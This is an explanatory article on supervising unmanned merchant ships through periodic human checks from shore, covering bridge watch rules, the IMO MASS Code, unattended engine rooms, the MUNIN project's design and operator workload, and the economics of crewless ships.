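# Periodic human checks instead of continuous monitoring on unmanned merchant ships

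## What does it mean to check on an unmanned ship only at intervals?

Periodic checking is a way to supervise a merchant ship with no crew aboard. Automation sails the ship along a planned route. At intervals, the ship sends a summary of its condition to an office on land, where a qualified person reads it. That person also responds to any alarm between checks, and can otherwise look after other ships or do other work. On a conventional ship, an officer stands on the bridge at every hour of the voyage.

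### The bridge watch

Ships run day and night, so the officers take turns in charge of the bridge, the high room with windows from which the crew navigate. Each shift is called a watch, and the officer of the watch stands in for the master, the captain of the ship. *B0*, a paper by Lehtovaara and Tervo from the marine equipment maker ABB, divides the officer's work into navigation, watchkeeping and radio watch. The officer plots the ship's position repeatedly, because each position helps to predict and test the next. Between plots, the officer checks the compasses and depth sounder for error, follows the passage plan, and listens to distress frequencies in case a message concerns the ship. The officer calls the master when in doubt, does not leave the bridge empty during the watch, and briefs the next officer at the end of it.

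Rule 5 of the 1972 international collision regulations requires every vessel to keep "a proper lookout by sight and hearing" at all times, and to use any other means that suit the conditions, such as radar. The lookout must be good enough to allow a full judgement of the situation and the risk of collision. Whether cameras and microphones can meet the sight and hearing requirement is legally disputed.

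The officer may be alone on the bridge by day in good conditions. A lookout joins at night, and a helmsman does too in special conditions. Lehtovaara and Tervo label these levels B1, B2 and B3.

The attention an officer on watch gives the ship varies. The work can be intense near the coast, but in mid-ocean, according to Lehtovaara and Tervo, an officer can spend an entire shift without touching any equipment, confirming by radar and by eye that nothing is out there. *Can unmanned ships improve navigational safety?* (Burmeister, Bruhn and colleagues, 2014) adds that officers on such crossings either recover from busier periods or catch up on paperwork. Both habits leave them with low situation awareness, meaning a poor grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. These descriptions come from people who are developing the alternative, and who present them as common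 experience rather than measurements. Still, a fair comparison would set a periodically checked ship against one watched by a real officer at four in the morning rather than by an ideal officer.

### Ships, centres and operators

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, settled much of the vocabulary in a non-mandatory code adopted in May 2026. IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) defines an autonomous ship, or MASS, as one that can operate independently of human interaction "to a varying degree". This wide definition covers both a fully crewed ship with one autonomous function and a ship with nobody on board. Extra automation alone does not make a ship a MASS, because the technology has to add to or replace something the crew would otherwise do.

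A remote operations centre is a place away from the ship from which people can operate some or all of its functions, and a remote operator is a qualified person who does so. An unmanned ship is one with no crew aboard for the part of the voyage in question. *Characterization of autonomy in merchant ships* (Rødseth, Nordahl and Hoem) points out that people use "unmanned" for an empty bridge, an empty engine control room or an empty ship, though a ship with an empty bridge may still have crew aboard. A ship can also be autonomous and still have a crew, but a ship with nobody aboard needs some ability to operate by itself if the radio link fails.

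Supervisory control, a term from the general study of automation, means that a person sets goals and intervenes while a machine does the steering. For ships, Rødseth and colleagues contrast it with remote control. A supervising operator oversees several ships and occasionally changes a speed or a track as part of normal procedure. An operator in remote control sends commands directly to one ship because its automation cannot handle the situation or was never meant to.

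### What exactly happens at intervals

Periodic checking is a form of supervisory control in which a person checks on the ship at intervals instead of watching it continuously. Burmeister and colleagues set out the design for MUNIN, a European research project on an unmanned bulk carrier. In open sea, the ship follows its voyage plan and monitors its surroundings. It may make small changes of course or speed within preset limits. It periodically transmits general status indicators to shore and calls for a person when its control system cannot handle a situation.

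In this design, the radar and cameras run continuously, and only human attention is periodic. How often the ship sends a report is separate from how often somebody reads one. A ship could send data every second to a screen that someone checks only once an hour. The interval between human checks is the one that matters for safety, and the reporting interval only limits how often a person can see new data.

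Alarms follow no schedule and go off when the automation detects trouble. Scheduled checks of the ship's reports are meant to catch silent faults, which are failures or errors that the automation does not detect and so raises no alarm about. For example, the ship's calculated position may slowly drift from its true position, or the software may classify a fishing boat as a wave. The interval between checks determines how long such a fault can last before a person has a chance to notice it.

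### Location, frequency and control

Much confusion about these ships comes from treating three questions as one: where the person is, how often the person looks, and who or what is in control. The answers vary independently, as a few common arrangements show.

| Arrangement | Where the person is | How often the person looks | What decides course and speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional bridge watch | On the bridge | All the time | The officer, often through an autopilot |
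| Periodically unmanned bridge | Elsewhere on the ship | When an alarm calls, or by choice on a portable display | Automation, until the officer returns |
| Remote control | Ashore | All the time | The remote operator |
| Continuous monitoring from shore | Ashore | All the time | Automation |
| Periodic checking from shore | Ashore | At intervals, and when an alarm calls | Automation |

The last two rows differ in only one column. An observer visiting the two centres might not see the difference, because both would be staffed. Rødseth and colleagues relay a conclusion of the MUNIN work that an unmanned ship will normally need a shore centre staffed around the clock. But an operator responsible for several ships may look at any one of them for only a small part of the shift, so continuous staffing does not mean that each ship is watched continuously.

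In a paper for Lee and Rødseth's *Proceedings of the 1st International Conference on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2018), Ørnulf Jan Rødseth of the Norwegian research institute SINTEF Ocean rates how closely people attend to a ship's controls on a scale from 0 to 3, with separate grades for those aboard and those ashore. A 0 means nobody is there, 1 means somebody is on call but away from the controls, 2 means somebody is at the controls without actively using them and may be minding other ships, and 3 means somebody is actively in control. L (local) marks the grade for people aboard, R (remote) marks the grade for people ashore, and a star shows which group is in charge. An unmanned ship under full remote control is L0R3\*, and a ship whose crew have left the bridge empty is L1\*R0.

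The scale is useful, but it measures readiness, not how often the operator checks the ship. An operator at grade 2 could look every minute or every two hours and the ship would have the same code. It can also be unclear who should get the star, even when everyone's location is known. For an engine room that is empty while the bridge is manned, Rødseth's text puts the bridge in charge, but his table gives the star to the engineers on call.

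Control also differs from responsibility. Under IMO's 2026 code, every autonomous ship has one human master at any given time, whoever or whatever is steering, and that master may work from a remote operations centre if nobody is aboard. Maritime law used to tie the master's authority to the bridge. Leite Neves da Luz writes in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control* that the office remains but its location changes. A person can therefore be responsible for a ship without being aboard, steering it or watching it at that moment.

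### The engine room that nobody sits in

Many cargo ships already use a similar arrangement in the engine room. Engineers once stood watch beside the machinery around the clock, but on these ships they now work by day and leave the engine room empty at night, with alarms wired to their cabins. The regulatory term is "periodically unattended machinery space", which people in the trade call UMS or E0.

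International acceptance came in October 1971 with IMO's *Recommendation on Safety Measures for Periodically Unattended Machinery Spaces of Cargo Ships* (1971). It defines a space as unattended when alarms, controls and instruments compensate for moving the watchkeeper to a place where he can no longer see, smell, feel or hear danger starting. Under this definition, even a space with an engineer in a control room next door counts as unattended, unless the engineer can see the machinery properly and somebody inspects it at reasonable intervals during the watch.

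Amendments to the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), the main treaty on ship safety, then set detailed requirements, which took effect on 1 September 1984. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Automated Main and Auxiliary Machinery* (1984) reprints them. The governing standard is that the ship must be as safe in all sailing conditions, including manoeuvring, as one with people in the engine room. The owner has to fit a good deal of equipment to meet it.

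The alarm system must sound in the machinery control room, in the engineers' public rooms and in at least one engineer's cabin, and also on the bridge if the fault needs the watch officer's attention. If nobody responds locally within a limited time, it sets off the general engineers' alarm. It has standby power, and losing the normal supply triggers an alarm. Accepting one alarm must not block another. The officer on the bridge must have full control of propeller speed and thrust. If the ship normally runs on one generator, a standby must start automatically when that one fails. If a serious malfunction presents an immediate danger, the affected part of the plant must shut down automatically. Larger engines also need detectors for oil mist in the crankcase, or an equivalent, because the mist can explode.

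Fire detection has its own rules, which remain in the text in force since January 2026, published by Overheid.nl as *Internationaal Verdrag voor de beveiliging van mensenlevens op zee, 1974* (1974). Detectors must quickly detect a fire starting anywhere in the space, and in most spaces heat sensors alone are not enough. The alarm must reach both the bridge and a responsible engineer.

Under the 1971 recommendation, bilge wells, the pits where leaked water collects, should generally hold more than the normal drainage from the longest period the space will stand empty. When placing the controls of sea valves, the designer must also consider how long a person needs to reach and work them as water comes in. The length of the absence and the speed of the human response were therefore already design considerations in 1971.

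Under IMO's 1971 text, the national authority agrees to an empty engine room only after initial operation has given grounds to expect reliable equipment. Systematic inspection and testing continue afterwards, and the ship carries enough people to man the engine room again if an essential alarm or control fails.

### Why the bridge is harder

The engine room precedent shows that regulators will accept alarms in place of people on watch, given enough safeguards. It does not prove that the bridge can also be left unattended, because the engine room was the easier case for several reasons.

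Most machinery faults show up in a measurement. SOLAS requires alarms for important pressures, temperatures and fluid levels, and an inspector can test each alarm against its set point. Dangers outside the ship include unlit boats, vessels that turn unexpectedly and half-sunk containers. Software has to detect each one, identify it and predict what it will do. In his 2018 paper in Lee and Rødseth, Rødseth observes that when engineers train such software by deep learning, in which a program learns from examples instead of following written rules, nobody can state its limits in advance, which makes a convincing test hard to design. An alarm can be set up to report a broken temperature sensor, but a fault alarm would not catch a classifier that mistakes a boat for a wave, because the classifier has not broken.

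Stopping machinery often makes it safe, but stopping a ship does not reliably do so. Rødseth notes that no state is completely safe for a ship against every outside force. A vessel that stops in a shipping lane or off a lee shore (a coast towards which the wind is blowing) avoids one danger but faces another. The SOLAS rules reflect this by limiting automatic shutdown of propulsion to cases that could lead to serious damage, complete breakdown or explosion.

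The 1971 recommendation explicitly assumes that qualified people are available to answer alarms. On a crewed ship, they are a few decks away and can smell the smoke or put a hand on the bearing. The empty engine room also depends on a manned bridge, where an officer receives alarms and may send somebody below to look around. Removing that officer removes one of the conditions that made it acceptable to leave the engine room unattended.

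### Two forms of the idea

There are two versions of periodic attention to the bridge. In the MUNIN version, no one is on board during the ocean passage. One crew takes the ship through coastal waters and disembarks, a shore centre oversees the crossing, and another crew boards near the destination. Any physical work needed during the crossing must wait until then or go undone.

In the other version, the crew stay aboard and only the bridge is empty. Lehtovaara and Tervo call this B0, one level below B1, which has a lone officer on the bridge. The officer may leave when the weather is good, visibility is clear, no land or fixed object lies ahead, no other ship is due to pass too close or too soon, there is no radio traffic, and the engine room is fit to run unattended. Before leaving, the officer tests the navigation equipment and alarms, confirms that the conditions hold, and records it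 all in the logbook. If the engine room loses its unattended status, so does the bridge, and the officer must return, but a bridge alarm does not automatically bring the engineers back. Researchers have since tested a periodically unmanned bridge in a simulator.

On an unmanned ship, "periodic" refers to the checks, which a person makes on a schedule. Under B0, it refers to the officer's absences from the bridge, during which the officer can consult radar and camera pictures on a portable device but mainly relies on being called. The B0 officer can also go up to the bridge, let their eyes adjust to the dark and look out of the window, whereas a remote operator has only what the sensors and the satellite link deliver.

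## How does the ship run between checks, and what does the operator see?

The European project MUNIN (Maritime Unmanned Navigation through Intelligence in Networks) worked out the crewless form of periodic checking between September 2012 and August 2015. It gave the first full account of how such a ship could cross an ocean. The ship was never built, but the project partners designed its systems and tested prototypes of some of them in simulators, with mixed results. Researchers still cite the project's figure of six ships per operator, and its designs for the ship's operating modes and the operator's screen remain the most detailed description of how periodic checking would work without a crew. Munin is also the name of one of the god Odin's two ravens, which flew out every morning and reported the news of the world in the evening, according to *Control centre for unmanned ships* (Rødseth,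 2014).

The ship was a dry bulk carrier, which carries loose cargo such as grain or ore. Porathe (2014), in *Human Factors in Remote Monitoring and Control of Unmanned Vessels*, describes a simulated ship 200 metres long that could carry 57,000 tonnes. MUNIN's summary brochure, *Research in Maritime Autonomous Systems*, gives about 75,000 tonnes and a speed of 16 knots. The partners chose a bulk carrier because it usually sails directly from one port to another across a long stretch of ocean, and its cargo needs little care.

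Crews handled the coastal stretches, and *Process map for autonomous navigation* (Bruhn, Burmeister and colleagues, 2013) excluded pilotage, berthing, narrow channels and traffic separation schemes (one-way lanes in busy waters) from the automated part. The design is therefore meant for the open ocean, where traffic is thin and land is far away.

### Why not move the bridge ashore?

In *Remote Monitoring and Control of Unmanned Vessels*, Porathe (2014) describes two extremes. At one, the owner gives the ship a destination and an arrival time and hears nothing more unless something goes wrong. At the other, each ship has a full copy of its bridge on land, with camera views in the windows, hydraulics that reproduce the ship's motion, and an officer and a lookout on duty. Supervision would then hardly differ from an ordinary watch.

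The satellite link made a full remote copy of the bridge unattractive. Porathe's slides put the cost of a remote bridge at 120,000 US dollars a month, and the MUNIN brochure adds that bandwidth was scarce in some regions. The link also introduces a delay, which the designers assumed to be about two seconds.

The chosen design needed far less traffic, with one very short message every four seconds and a long one every 15 to 60 minutes. *Architecture specification* (Rødseth, Tjora and Baltzersen, 2014) puts the traffic in normal running at a few hundred bytes a minute, or around half a megabyte a day, which is less than many single phone photographs. Software aboard keeps the traffic this low by condensing its measurements into a few indicators of condition, and the operator requests the underlying values only when an indicator looks wrong. In a quiet hour, the operator therefore receives mostly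 the software's summary, so an error in the software can carry over into what the operator sees.

### From routine sailing to fail-to-safe

The ship is always in one of a few modes. The mode determines what the automation may do alone, what data the ship sends ashore and what the operator has to do.

In its normal state, *autonomous execution*, the ship follows its voyage plan and sends periodic updates ashore. The operator only has to renew the plan from time to time. The ship stays in this state until something makes the plan unsuitable, such as a storm ahead or a vessel that has the right of way.

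The ship then enters *autonomous control*. Its controller changes course or speed by itself, within limits the centre has set beforehand. The ship now sends data ashore when an event occurs instead of on a timetable, and the controller may prompt the operator to acknowledge a decision. If it cannot solve the problem within its limits, it signals for help.

The specification by Rødseth and colleagues describes two forms of *remote control*. In the indirect form, the operator sends a new plan or waypoints, and the controller aboard still turns them into rudder and engine commands. In the direct form, the operator commands the ship's systems, and the controller keeps monitoring but no longer steers. Direct control needs a live link carrying navigational data, so the centre can reserve the expensive connection for the rare hours when a person steers.

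*Fail-to-safe* is MUNIN's name for a fallback mode. The ship enters it when it has lost contact and has also met a condition for which it needs new instructions; losing contact alone is not enough. It may also enter this mode if the centre responds too slowly to a critical situation. The controller then selects one of several plans that the operators supplied in advance. The dashboard has labels for drifting, anchoring and heaving to, which means holding the ship nearly still with its bow towards the weather. The staff ashore start planning a recovery. Rødseth lists the communication in this mode as "none", so they might know only the ship's last report and the plans available to it.

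The specification also defines what the operator is doing in each case and pairs it with the ship's typical mode and warning flag colour. The pairings are not strict, because an operator can investigate a healthy ship.

| Operator's activity | Ship's typical mode | Typical flag |
|---|---|---|
| Passive monitoring: ready to step in, perhaps busy with other ships | Autonomous execution | Green |
| Active monitoring: examining this ship's indicators | Autonomous control | Yellow |
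| Investigation: requesting detailed data from systems aboard | Autonomous control | Red |
| Update: changing parts of the plan or the alarm thresholds | Indirect remote control | Green |
| Indirect operation: steering through the ship's controller | Indirect remote control | Yellow |
| Direct operation: commanding the ship's systems | Direct remote control | Red |
| Intervention: changing engine or bridge settings, usually without steering | Fail-to-safe | Red |
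| Lost communication | Fail-to-safe | Red |

As the "update" row shows, operators who rely on alarms to call them can also change the thresholds that trigger those alarms. An operator tired of false alarms could loosen a threshold and make later trouble harder to detect.

### Nine panels and three colours

The designers asked six nautical officers with experience of ferries, cruise ships, car carriers and other cargo ships what an operator would need to know. The resulting list had 145 items, which the designers sorted into nine groups, one for each panel on the dashboard, the screen that summarises a single ship. Porathe's slides give examples.

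| Panel | Some of the information beneath it |
|---|---|
| Voyage | Voyage plan, fuel |
| Sailing | Position, heading, speed, whether the ship is inside its planned box on the chart |
| Observations | Nearby ships and how close they will pass, radar and camera images, weather, radio calls, outdoor sound |
| Safety and emergencies | Fire alarms, water coming in, anchors |
| Security | Intruder alarms, door locks, logins to the ship |
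| Cargo, stability and strength | Tank levels, movement and temperature in the holds |
| Technical | Engine speed, thrusters, electrical supply |
| Shore control centre | Control mode, state of the communication links |
| Administration | Logs, running total of communication costs |

*Final Report Shore Control Centre* (MacKinnon, Man and Baldauf, 2015) explains what the panel colours mean. Green means that everything in the panel is within its preset limits. Yellow marks a non-critical problem, which the operator must look at and verify but may not have to act on at once. Red marks a critical problem, which the operator must investigate and correct immediately. A top flag for the whole ship changes colour with the panels, and a ring beside them shows the ship's mode.

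The demands on the operator differ between two test scenarios. In the first, the unmanned ship has to give way to another vessel and its software makes the correct manoeuvre. The operator gets a notification and keeps watching until the ships are clear of each other. In the second, the other vessel should give way but does not. The operator gets a red flag, assesses the situation with a supervisor and takes remote control if appropriate.

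In the system MacKinnon and colleagues describe, the ship sends a yellow or red flag when a value passes its threshold and the controller cannot correct it. A fault that the controller is offsetting could therefore stay green. Porathe's conference paper illustrates this danger with an example from the design researcher Donald Norman. An airliner on autopilot slowly loses power in one engine. The autopilot compensates without any sign to the crew until it can correct no further, and the aircraft rolls into a dive. A human co-pilot would have mentioned much earlier that the controls needed more and more correction.

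Other MUNIN screens partly address this problem. Trend lines plot a measurement's past and, where possible, its forecast, so an operator can notice a slow change that has not crossed a threshold. A time view shows the voyage in days and hours and marks tasks such as telling the pilot when the ship will arrive. It can also warn that two ships will need the same operator at the same time. A status bar compares the hours left to port with the hours the ship's parts should last before their next service. These screens help only if somebody opens them while the flags are green, which is the purpose of the periodic check.

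### Six ships to an operator

Each workstation had six displays, including the dashboard, an electronic chart, radar, weather and a conning display (the ship's main steering and engine readings). An overview of the operator's six ships stayed in view, and the operator checked the ships by cycling through their dashboards.

The project's final report does not set a timetable for this round. Porathe, who was responsible for designing the centre, later explained the figure of six ships per operator in *Remote Monitoring of Autonomous Ships* (2022). Each operator was to visit every vessel once an hour and spend ten minutes "virtually onboard". Six such visits fill the hour, leaving no time for an alarm, a phone call or a break. Porathe jokes that he would now say five ships and ten minutes for coffee, but he thinks the number should vary with traffic, weather, the ship's condition and the operator's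 experience.

The figure thus came from dividing up the hour, before any test of how much a person can take in. Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025), in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, doubt that the figure is realistic. They report that even one unmanned ship is hard to monitor effectively with current screens.

The designers assumed that every 30 ships would have five regular operators, supported by one supervisor, one engineer, one captain and one relief operator. That makes nine people on duty, compared with at least 30 officers on watch for 30 conventional ships at sea. These were planning assumptions for mature technology, and a full centre would look after about 100 ships.

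The operator, who would have a navigator's background, notices the problem and handles it if that can be done from the workstation. The supervisor manages the workload, moves ships between operators and decides whether to call the engineer or the captain. The engineer, an experienced and licensed ship's engineer, deals with machinery. The captain heads the group and, the designers assume, has the same legal responsibility for each ship as a captain on board. If a ship needs precise steering from shore, the captain and operator move to a separate situation room, which has a copy of the ship's bridge and software that predicts how the ship will respond to each command. There the operator quickly brings the captain up to date, because the captain may not have been following that ship at all.

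### What is continuous?

MUNIN gave each operator six ships and defined normal activity as peripheral awareness, during which the operator's attention may be on another ship, but its researchers did not usually describe this as periodic checking. In their brochure, the centre "continuously monitors and controls" the ship. CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*, on the European Union's research website, uses the same words, and MacKinnon and colleagues write that the navigation systems "must be continuously monitored" from shore.

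Monitoring can be described as both continuous and periodic, because the automation runs without a break while a person looks closely at each ship only at intervals. The alarm link is also continuous as long as the satellite connection holds. Short messages arrive every few seconds, so the centre can keep a nearly live display of every ship.

The permanent row of flags falls somewhere between continuous monitoring and periodic checks. An operator who glances at it every minute is in a sense monitoring continuously, but only monitoring the alarms. A flag is green both when all is well and when the software has missed a fault. The operator can catch a missed fault only by looking at the ship more closely, which the plan Porathe describes allowed for ten minutes per ship in every hour.

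Porathe (2023) writes in *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships* that the centre is in "constant control" of the ship and calls this legally important, so the stronger wording may also have had a legal use.

### A quiet day and a faulty pump

Suppose one of the six ships is sailing from London to Venezuela, the voyage on Porathe's sample screens. The operator opens its dashboard and sees nine green panels and the mode ring at autonomous execution. The chart shows the ship inside its planned box. The radar list shows no vessel that will pass close, and the weather matches the forecast. The status bar shows 240 hours to the destination and 380 hours until the most critical part needs service, and it marks a possible repair stop at Gran Canaria, 135 hours away. The operator scans the engine trends and moves on to the next ship.

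Suppose a fuel injection pump on the main engine malfunctions. The pump forces fuel into a cylinder at high pressure, so a faulty one can reduce the engine's power. *Final Report Autonomous Engine Room* (Schmidt, Fentzahn and colleagues, 2015) describes a design in which software monitors the engine's key values, recognises the pattern of a failure and starts countermeasures to limit the damage. The prototype recognised only a few specified faults and could not carry out countermeasures.

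The operator on shore sees the fault as a yellow flag. In a test scenario written by MacKinnon and colleagues, the operator then acknowledges the message and brings in the situation team. The engineer analyses the malfunction, plans the maintenance and makes a recommendation to the captain, who decides and tells the operator what to do. Meanwhile, the supervisor can move some of the operator's other five ships to the relief workstation.

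The decision might depend on the status bar. Suppose the engineer concludes that with this pump the engine can be relied on for only 200 hours (an invented figure). The ship can no longer count on reaching Venezuela, but it can reach Gran Canaria with 65 hours to spare. The captain chooses the repair stop, and the operator uploads a new voyage plan instead of steering the ship from shore. The ship then follows the new plan autonomously.

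Because repairs must wait until the ship reaches port, the machinery must tolerate faults for much longer than on a crewed ship. Schmidt and colleagues aimed for an engine that could run for 500 hours, nearly 21 days, without anyone touching it. They specified three diesel generators and a pump jet that could propel the ship if its single main engine failed.

Slow wear in the pump would have been harder to detect. If every reading had stayed within its limits, no flag would have changed, and the operator's best chance would have been to notice a bend in a trend line during one of the ten-minute visits.

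### What later designs changed

Everyone had hours to think about the pump. A close encounter with another ship may leave much less time, and it may happen while the operator is busy with a different vessel. Porathe's later work deals with such encounters. His 2022 paper sketches an alert screen that always puts the same information in the same place: an icon for the type of problem, the visibility and wind at the ship, a chart or camera view, a short statement of the problem, the rule that applies, and what the automation is about to do. A clock counts down to the action. In his example, another vessel has failed to give way, and the ship will manoeuvre in 36 seconds.

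That is very little time for somebody who was thinking about another ship. But the automation acts without an answer when the clock reaches zero, even if the operator is absent or the link has failed. Under MUNIN's red flag, a person had to investigate and correct the problem, with fail-to-safe as the fallback if nobody did. On the newer screen, the operator sees the proposed solution first and can approve it early or change it. Porathe acknowledges that the screen does not open if the automation has not detected the problem.

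In his 2023 paper, Porathe adds alternatives that the operator can choose with a click. He argues for them using the example of the cruise ship *Viking Sky*, which lost all power in a storm off Norway in March 2019 with 1,373 people aboard. Its generators had shut down automatically because of low lubricating oil pressure, and the ship drifted to within about a ship's length of grounding. Porathe would have given the crew an option to defer the shutdown, at the risk of wrecking the engines, because sheltered water was half an hour away. He prefers steering from shore through commands such as a new heading or a dragged waypoint, because a remote operator may have lost the skill to handle the ship by hand.

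He also changes how the work is shared out. The automation would have a stated readiness level for each operator, indicating how long that person may need to respond. Each shift would mix open-ocean ships with some that need closer attention, such as those entering port, so that operators have neither too little nor too much to do.

Zhang and colleagues reviewed 100 studies. Some of the designs they describe put warnings and ship data directly on the sea chart instead of in separate panels, or colour nearby traffic by collision risk on a five-step scale. Others display the collision rule behind a decision and how well the manoeuvre complies with it. The reviewers propose a screen that gives more or less explanation according to the risk and the operator's workload. Many of these designs are still prototypes or simulations, and the added explanations do not consistently improve situation awareness.

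Current projects also extend beyond ocean bulk carriers. Ocean Autonomy Cluster, a Norwegian industry group, describes a standardised centre that brings navigation, engine rooms and cranes into one control platform. *Designing a Remote Supervisory Operation Interface for Autonomous Urban Passenger Ferries* (Yang, 2026) applies shore supervision to city ferries.

The roles have become more formal. EMSA, the European Maritime Safety Agency, divides a centre's work into monitoring, direct control, emergency response and planning. Its model has navigators, engineers and a system administrator at the operational level, with senior navigators and senior engineers above them. MUNIN's staffing plan has no equivalent of the administrator. Neurohr, Saager and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers*, note that the agency's study used a bulk carrier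 as one of its example ships and led to a basic and an advanced curriculum. They also cite a standard from the classification society DNV that lists the skills remote operators need in communication, navigation, machinery and cargo. The UK government's *RO Competency Tables* set out what a remote operator must be able to explain and how to assess it.

Zhang and colleagues distinguish between a backup operator, who evaluates incoming information and decides whether to take over, and a passive operator, who stands by until the system asks. With periodic checking, the same person is a backup operator during the ten-minute check and a passive operator for the rest of the hour.

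## Why would a shipowner choose this, and who is trying it?

The MUNIN project began with the idea of slower ships. A ship burns much less fuel at low speed, but the voyage takes longer, so the owner pays the crew for more days and the crew spend more of the year away from home. According to CORDIS, this trade-off made an unmanned ship seem worth studying. With nobody aboard, a slower crossing doesn't add to the wages paid at sea.

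Developers also point to a shortage of officers. Krogness, in *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner*, cites a 2021 industry report that forecast a shortfall of about 89,000 officers by 2026. Krogness adds that work ashore would suit people who want a family life, or who cannot work aboard because they use a wheelchair.

*Towards a Vision of Bridge Zero* (Koskinen, Laarni and colleagues, 2024) reports on a Finnish workshop about the periodically unmanned bridge. The eleven participants, from industry and research, expected a lack of seafarers to become a serious problem. But they also noted a weakness in the shortage argument: owners can hire skilled seafarers from countries where wages are much lower, which makes replacing crews less urgent.

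Workshop participants hoped for better well-being and more meaningful work at sea. An officer who does not have to watch an empty ocean could sleep or do another job. Less fatigue should also mean fewer accidents, but MUNIN's own publications differ on how many fewer. CORDIS reports that a roughly tenfold cut in the risk of collision and foundering is possible, mainly because fatigue disappears. *Quantitative assessment* (Kretschmann, Rødseth and colleagues, 2015) summarises a master's thesis on the same two dangers and describes the risk of an accident as only "slightly lower". This disagreement makes the tenfold figure too uncertain for an owner to budget on.

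The remaining argument is that owners can save on staff by having one person ashore look after several ships, checking each periodically instead of watching it continuously. Kretschmann and colleagues calculate that a centre must employ at least 5.7 people to keep one desk staffed around the clock, allowing for holidays, training and absence. Giving every ship its own remote watchkeeper would therefore move the bridge watch ashore without saving much.

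### MUNIN's comparison with a manned ship

In 2015, Kretschmann and colleagues compared the costs of two new bulk carriers, each 230 metres long, over 25 years. One had a crew of about 20, while the other crossed the ocean unmanned under MUNIN's arrangement of one operator for every six ships. Both earned the same income, so only costs mattered. The study discounted future costs at 8% a year, which makes a dollar saved many years later worth much less than a dollar saved now.

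In these terms, the manned ship cost 158.4 million US dollars to buy and run. The unmanned ship cost 7 million less, a saving of about 4%.

| Difference from the manned ship | Value over 25 years (million US dollars) |
|---|---|
| No crew aboard | +10.5 |
| Lower fuel use, after paying for dearer port calls | +2.8 |
| Shore centre, and maintenance crews in port | −2.8 |
| Higher building price | −3.4 |
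| Total, after rounding | +7.0 |

The fuel saving comes from leaving out the deckhouse, the block that contains the cabins and bridge. Without it, the ship is about 7.6% lighter when empty and has less wind resistance. It also needs no galley, laundry or air conditioning, which cuts its electricity use at sea by 40%. None of the saving comes from slow steaming, because both ships had the same speed and yearly timetable in the study. When the researchers removed the fuel savings and counted only the change in crewing, the gain fell to 1.1 million dollars.

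Some of the inputs are little more than guesses. The researchers tried to estimate the cost of building the unmanned ship with standard formulas but got no sensible result, so they assumed it would cost 10% more than a manned ship. If it costs 20% more, the gain halves to 3.6 million, and at about 30% more the gain disappears. They also assumed that port calls would cost 20% more, because nobody had worked out how the crews for coastal waters would get on and off.

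The biggest problem with the comparison is fuel. It assumes that both ships burn heavy fuel oil, which is cheap but so thick and dirty that it needs heating and cleaning on board. MUNIN's engineers thought this too risky on a ship without a crew, and the project did not solve the problem. They recommended marine diesel instead, which the study priced at 1,082 dollars a tonne against 659 for heavy fuel oil. If only the unmanned ship switches to diesel, the headline gain of 7 million becomes a loss of 29.7 million. If environmental rules force both ships to use diesel, the unmanned ship is 8.5 million cheaper.

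Sharing operators between ships accounts for roughly a third of the 7 million dollar gain. This is an estimate from the study's wage figures, because the study did not price a centre with one operator per ship. Its centre employs 169 people for 90 ships, including 86 regular operators who each earn about 48,000 dollars a year. Keeping one operator on duty for each ship would take about 513 regular operators. That would add some 226,000 dollars per ship per year, or 2.4 million over the ship's life. The gain would shrink to about 4.6 million, and the gain from crewing alone would become a loss. Sharing operators helps, but the choice of fuel matters about fifteen times as much.

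The six-ship figure depends on how often ships need unplanned help. CORDIS reports that the planners expected a ship to need it only once in 1,000 hours, so an operator's desk with six ships would get a call about once a week. If the ships needed help every day, the centre would need more operators and would lose some of the saving.

The researchers also priced MUNIN's version of the periodically unmanned bridge, in which a shore centre watches the ship while the bridge is empty. The owner could employ two deck officers instead of four, saving about 112,000 dollars a year, but would pay about 31,000 dollars a year for the shore centre's watch, which the study calls "ship sitting". Over 25 years, the difference is worth 859,000 dollars. The owner would lose money if the new navigation system cost more than that to buy and maintain.

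A later version of the study was less favourable to the unmanned ship. Kretschmann, Burmeister and Jahn (2017), in *Analyzing the economic benefit of unmanned autonomous ships*, estimated a lifetime gain of 4.3 million dollars and a 3.4% reduction in the freight rate needed to cover costs. The MUNIN project had already given up on converting existing ships. Its *New Ship Designs for Autonomous Vessels* calls the original plan, a refitted bulk carrier, "not very realistic" because the costs would exceed the benefits. CORDIS lists more promising candidates, such as large container ships between China and the west coast of the United States, offshore supply vessels, and small battery-powered container shuttles.

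### Later estimates

*Study on the Economic Implications of Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS)* (Küchle, Burmeister and Pache, 2022) studied a smaller bulk carrier in the Baltic. It is not an independent check, because its authors work at Fraunhofer CML, the German institute that led MUNIN's financial analysis, and Burmeister also co-wrote the 2017 paper. The results depend heavily on the size and style of the shore centre.

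| Shore centre | Lifetime gain per ship (million US dollars) |
|---|---|
| Large, monitoring several ships per operator | 7.16 |
| Small, steering ships by direct remote control | 3.1 |
| One ship with its own captains around the clock | About 0.5 |

The large centre costs 152,000 dollars per ship per year and the small one 549,000. Much of the difference comes from sharing attention across ships, though the study does not separate this saving from the other advantages of size. According to the study, early centres will probably resemble the small one, because the first ships will need close supervision. The first owners would therefore pay for near-continuous attention and might wait years for the savings from periodic checks.

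Küchle and colleagues based their figures on interviews with experts and call them informed estimates, not hard evidence. The lifetime totals also leave out fuel and port charges. Since fuel costs determined the result for MUNIN's ship, these gains can't be compared with its 7 million.

Kooij, Kana and Hekkenberg (2021), in *A task-based analysis of the economic viability*, studied a 135-metre container ship sailing between Belfast and Antwerp with eleven people aboard. They grouped the crew's work into ten clusters, such as mooring, navigation and engine maintenance, and calculated the cheapest crew that could do the remaining work at each stage of automation.

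Automating navigation in open water saved only 67,200 euros a year, or 5.7% of crew costs, which is what the owner pays for two deck boys, the lowest-paid people aboard. The higher-paid officers stayed because the ship still needed nine people to get in and out of port. Moving mooring, deck maintenance, paperwork and several other jobs to machines or shore staff brought the total crew saving to 48.3%, before subtracting the cost of those machines and staff.

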